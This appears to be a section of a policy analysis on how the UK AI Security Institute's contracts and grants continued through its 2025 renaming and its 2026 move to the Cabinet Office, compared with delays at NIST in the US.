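The institute kept commissioning other work under its new name. It bought help recruiting people for studies (Find Tender, *AI Security Institute*) and an outside review of its methods for assessing risk (Find Tender, *Justification*, 2025). The infrastructure contract in Contracts Finder (2026), which Stotles lists under RAND Europe, ran from January to July 2026, so the institute's contracts don't all have to stop when the financial year ends on March 31.

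DSIT described a short-term contract with Avella Security in June 2026 as necessary for "immediate continuity" of the institute's work (Find Tender, *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services*, 2026). The contract came 16 months after the renaming and covered security and program support, not model testing. DSIT didn't say why the existing arrangements were running out.

DSIT could still have canceled a purchase without the public knowing. It invited bids for the cyber contract from an approved list of companies without first publishing an open call. If it had dropped a similar competition in February 2025, only the companies on the list might have known. The Contracts Finder notice for the evaluation fund also appeared almost a year after the award, so the lack of a notice in the first few months is weak evidence that no purchase was made.

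### Grants

The institute opened a new grant program, the Challenge Fund, on March 5, 2025, 19 days after the renaming. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the fund had £5 million and offered up to £200,000 per project. Nineteen days is very little time to design a program of that size, so the institute had probably planned it under its old name.

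The fund's timetable is less clear. DSIT promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the March entry in Contracts Finder has a closing date of August 1, about 21 weeks after the opening. The 12 weeks may have applied to each application separately. Contracts Finder listed the fund again on July 3 with the same closing date, so the second listing was not an extension. Each entry gives April 1, 2026, as both the start and end date, which suggests a placeholder rather than a long delay.

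If the institute cut any outside funding without announcing it, the most likely case is an older program, the Systemic Safety Grants. The institute launched the grants before the renaming with £4 million for about 20 projects and planned to spend £8.5 million in all, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. It is unclear whether the other £4.5 million went to later rounds. The Challenge Fund is close to that amount and may have replaced them, but no document connects the two programs. Even if it did, the institute would still have been funding outside research, but on a new set of topics.

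### A new department in 2026

The UK institute went through a much bigger reorganization in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across departments. At the end of November, the web page for a letter from the institute's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), still described the institute as part of DSIT.

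This move could affect suppliers more than the new name does. The institute bought outside work through a commercial team that DSIT shared with the energy department, so evaluators may now have to deal with a different buying office. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop warned of uncertainty for research institutions that had relied on the department's funding. She also noted that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost productivity. Her estimate covers reorganizations in general, and she did not identify a delayed testing contract.

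Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reports mixed reactions from industry. One consultant expected slower policymaking and less expertise in government. But the AI minister moved with the institute, and putting both close to the prime minister may give AI testing more political support than it had in DSIT. The government also appointed a new vice-chair of the institute in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

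British budget rules allow for moves like this. Departments have to record which function is moving, when, and how their spending limits will change. They normally do this in the Supplementary Estimates, presented in January or February. No public evidence so far suggests that the move has delayed an evaluation contract, but four months is too short to judge because some notices appear so late.

### What the comparison can show

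The most useful comparison is between the UK institute before and after its name changed in February 2025. It kept the same department, chair, budget rules and list of approved suppliers, and Britain did not change its government. The institute's known purchases continued, and it signed a larger evaluation contract than its earlier ones. This is good evidence that a new name and a narrower mission don't have to interrupt outside work, although it rests on only a few contracts.

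The UK case doesn't show what would have happened if the institute had lost money, because it had £66 million for the year after the renaming. The US case doesn't easily show this either. NIST's AI program had money left over at the end of FY2025, so its slow purchasing wasn't simply caused by a lack of funds. The US renaming also came within months of a change of administration, threatened dismissals and a new approval process for contracts.

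Purchasing methods explain some of the difference in speed. The UK institute's evaluation fund began 12 days after the bid deadline, the infrastructure work after 31 days and the Faculty contract after 56. NIST needed 122 days from the final deadline to its first known order for chemical and biological tests. NIST first had to set up new agreements with five organizations, while the British purchases went to suppliers that could take orders through existing arrangements. NIST might have moved faster with similar arrangements, despite the same budget delays.

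Hiring is another difference. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the UK institute with bringing top technical staff into government despite paying less than the private sector. Having more specialists in-house should make outside work easier to commission and check. Some of the institute's hiring advantage comes from its larger budget, so the effects of money and staffing are hard to separate.

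The institute's move to the Cabinet Office may eventually be a better test of whether reorganization disrupts contracts, since its country and budget system stayed the same. But the government promised it another £120 million only three months later. If its contracts continue smoothly this winter, the extra money could be one reason.
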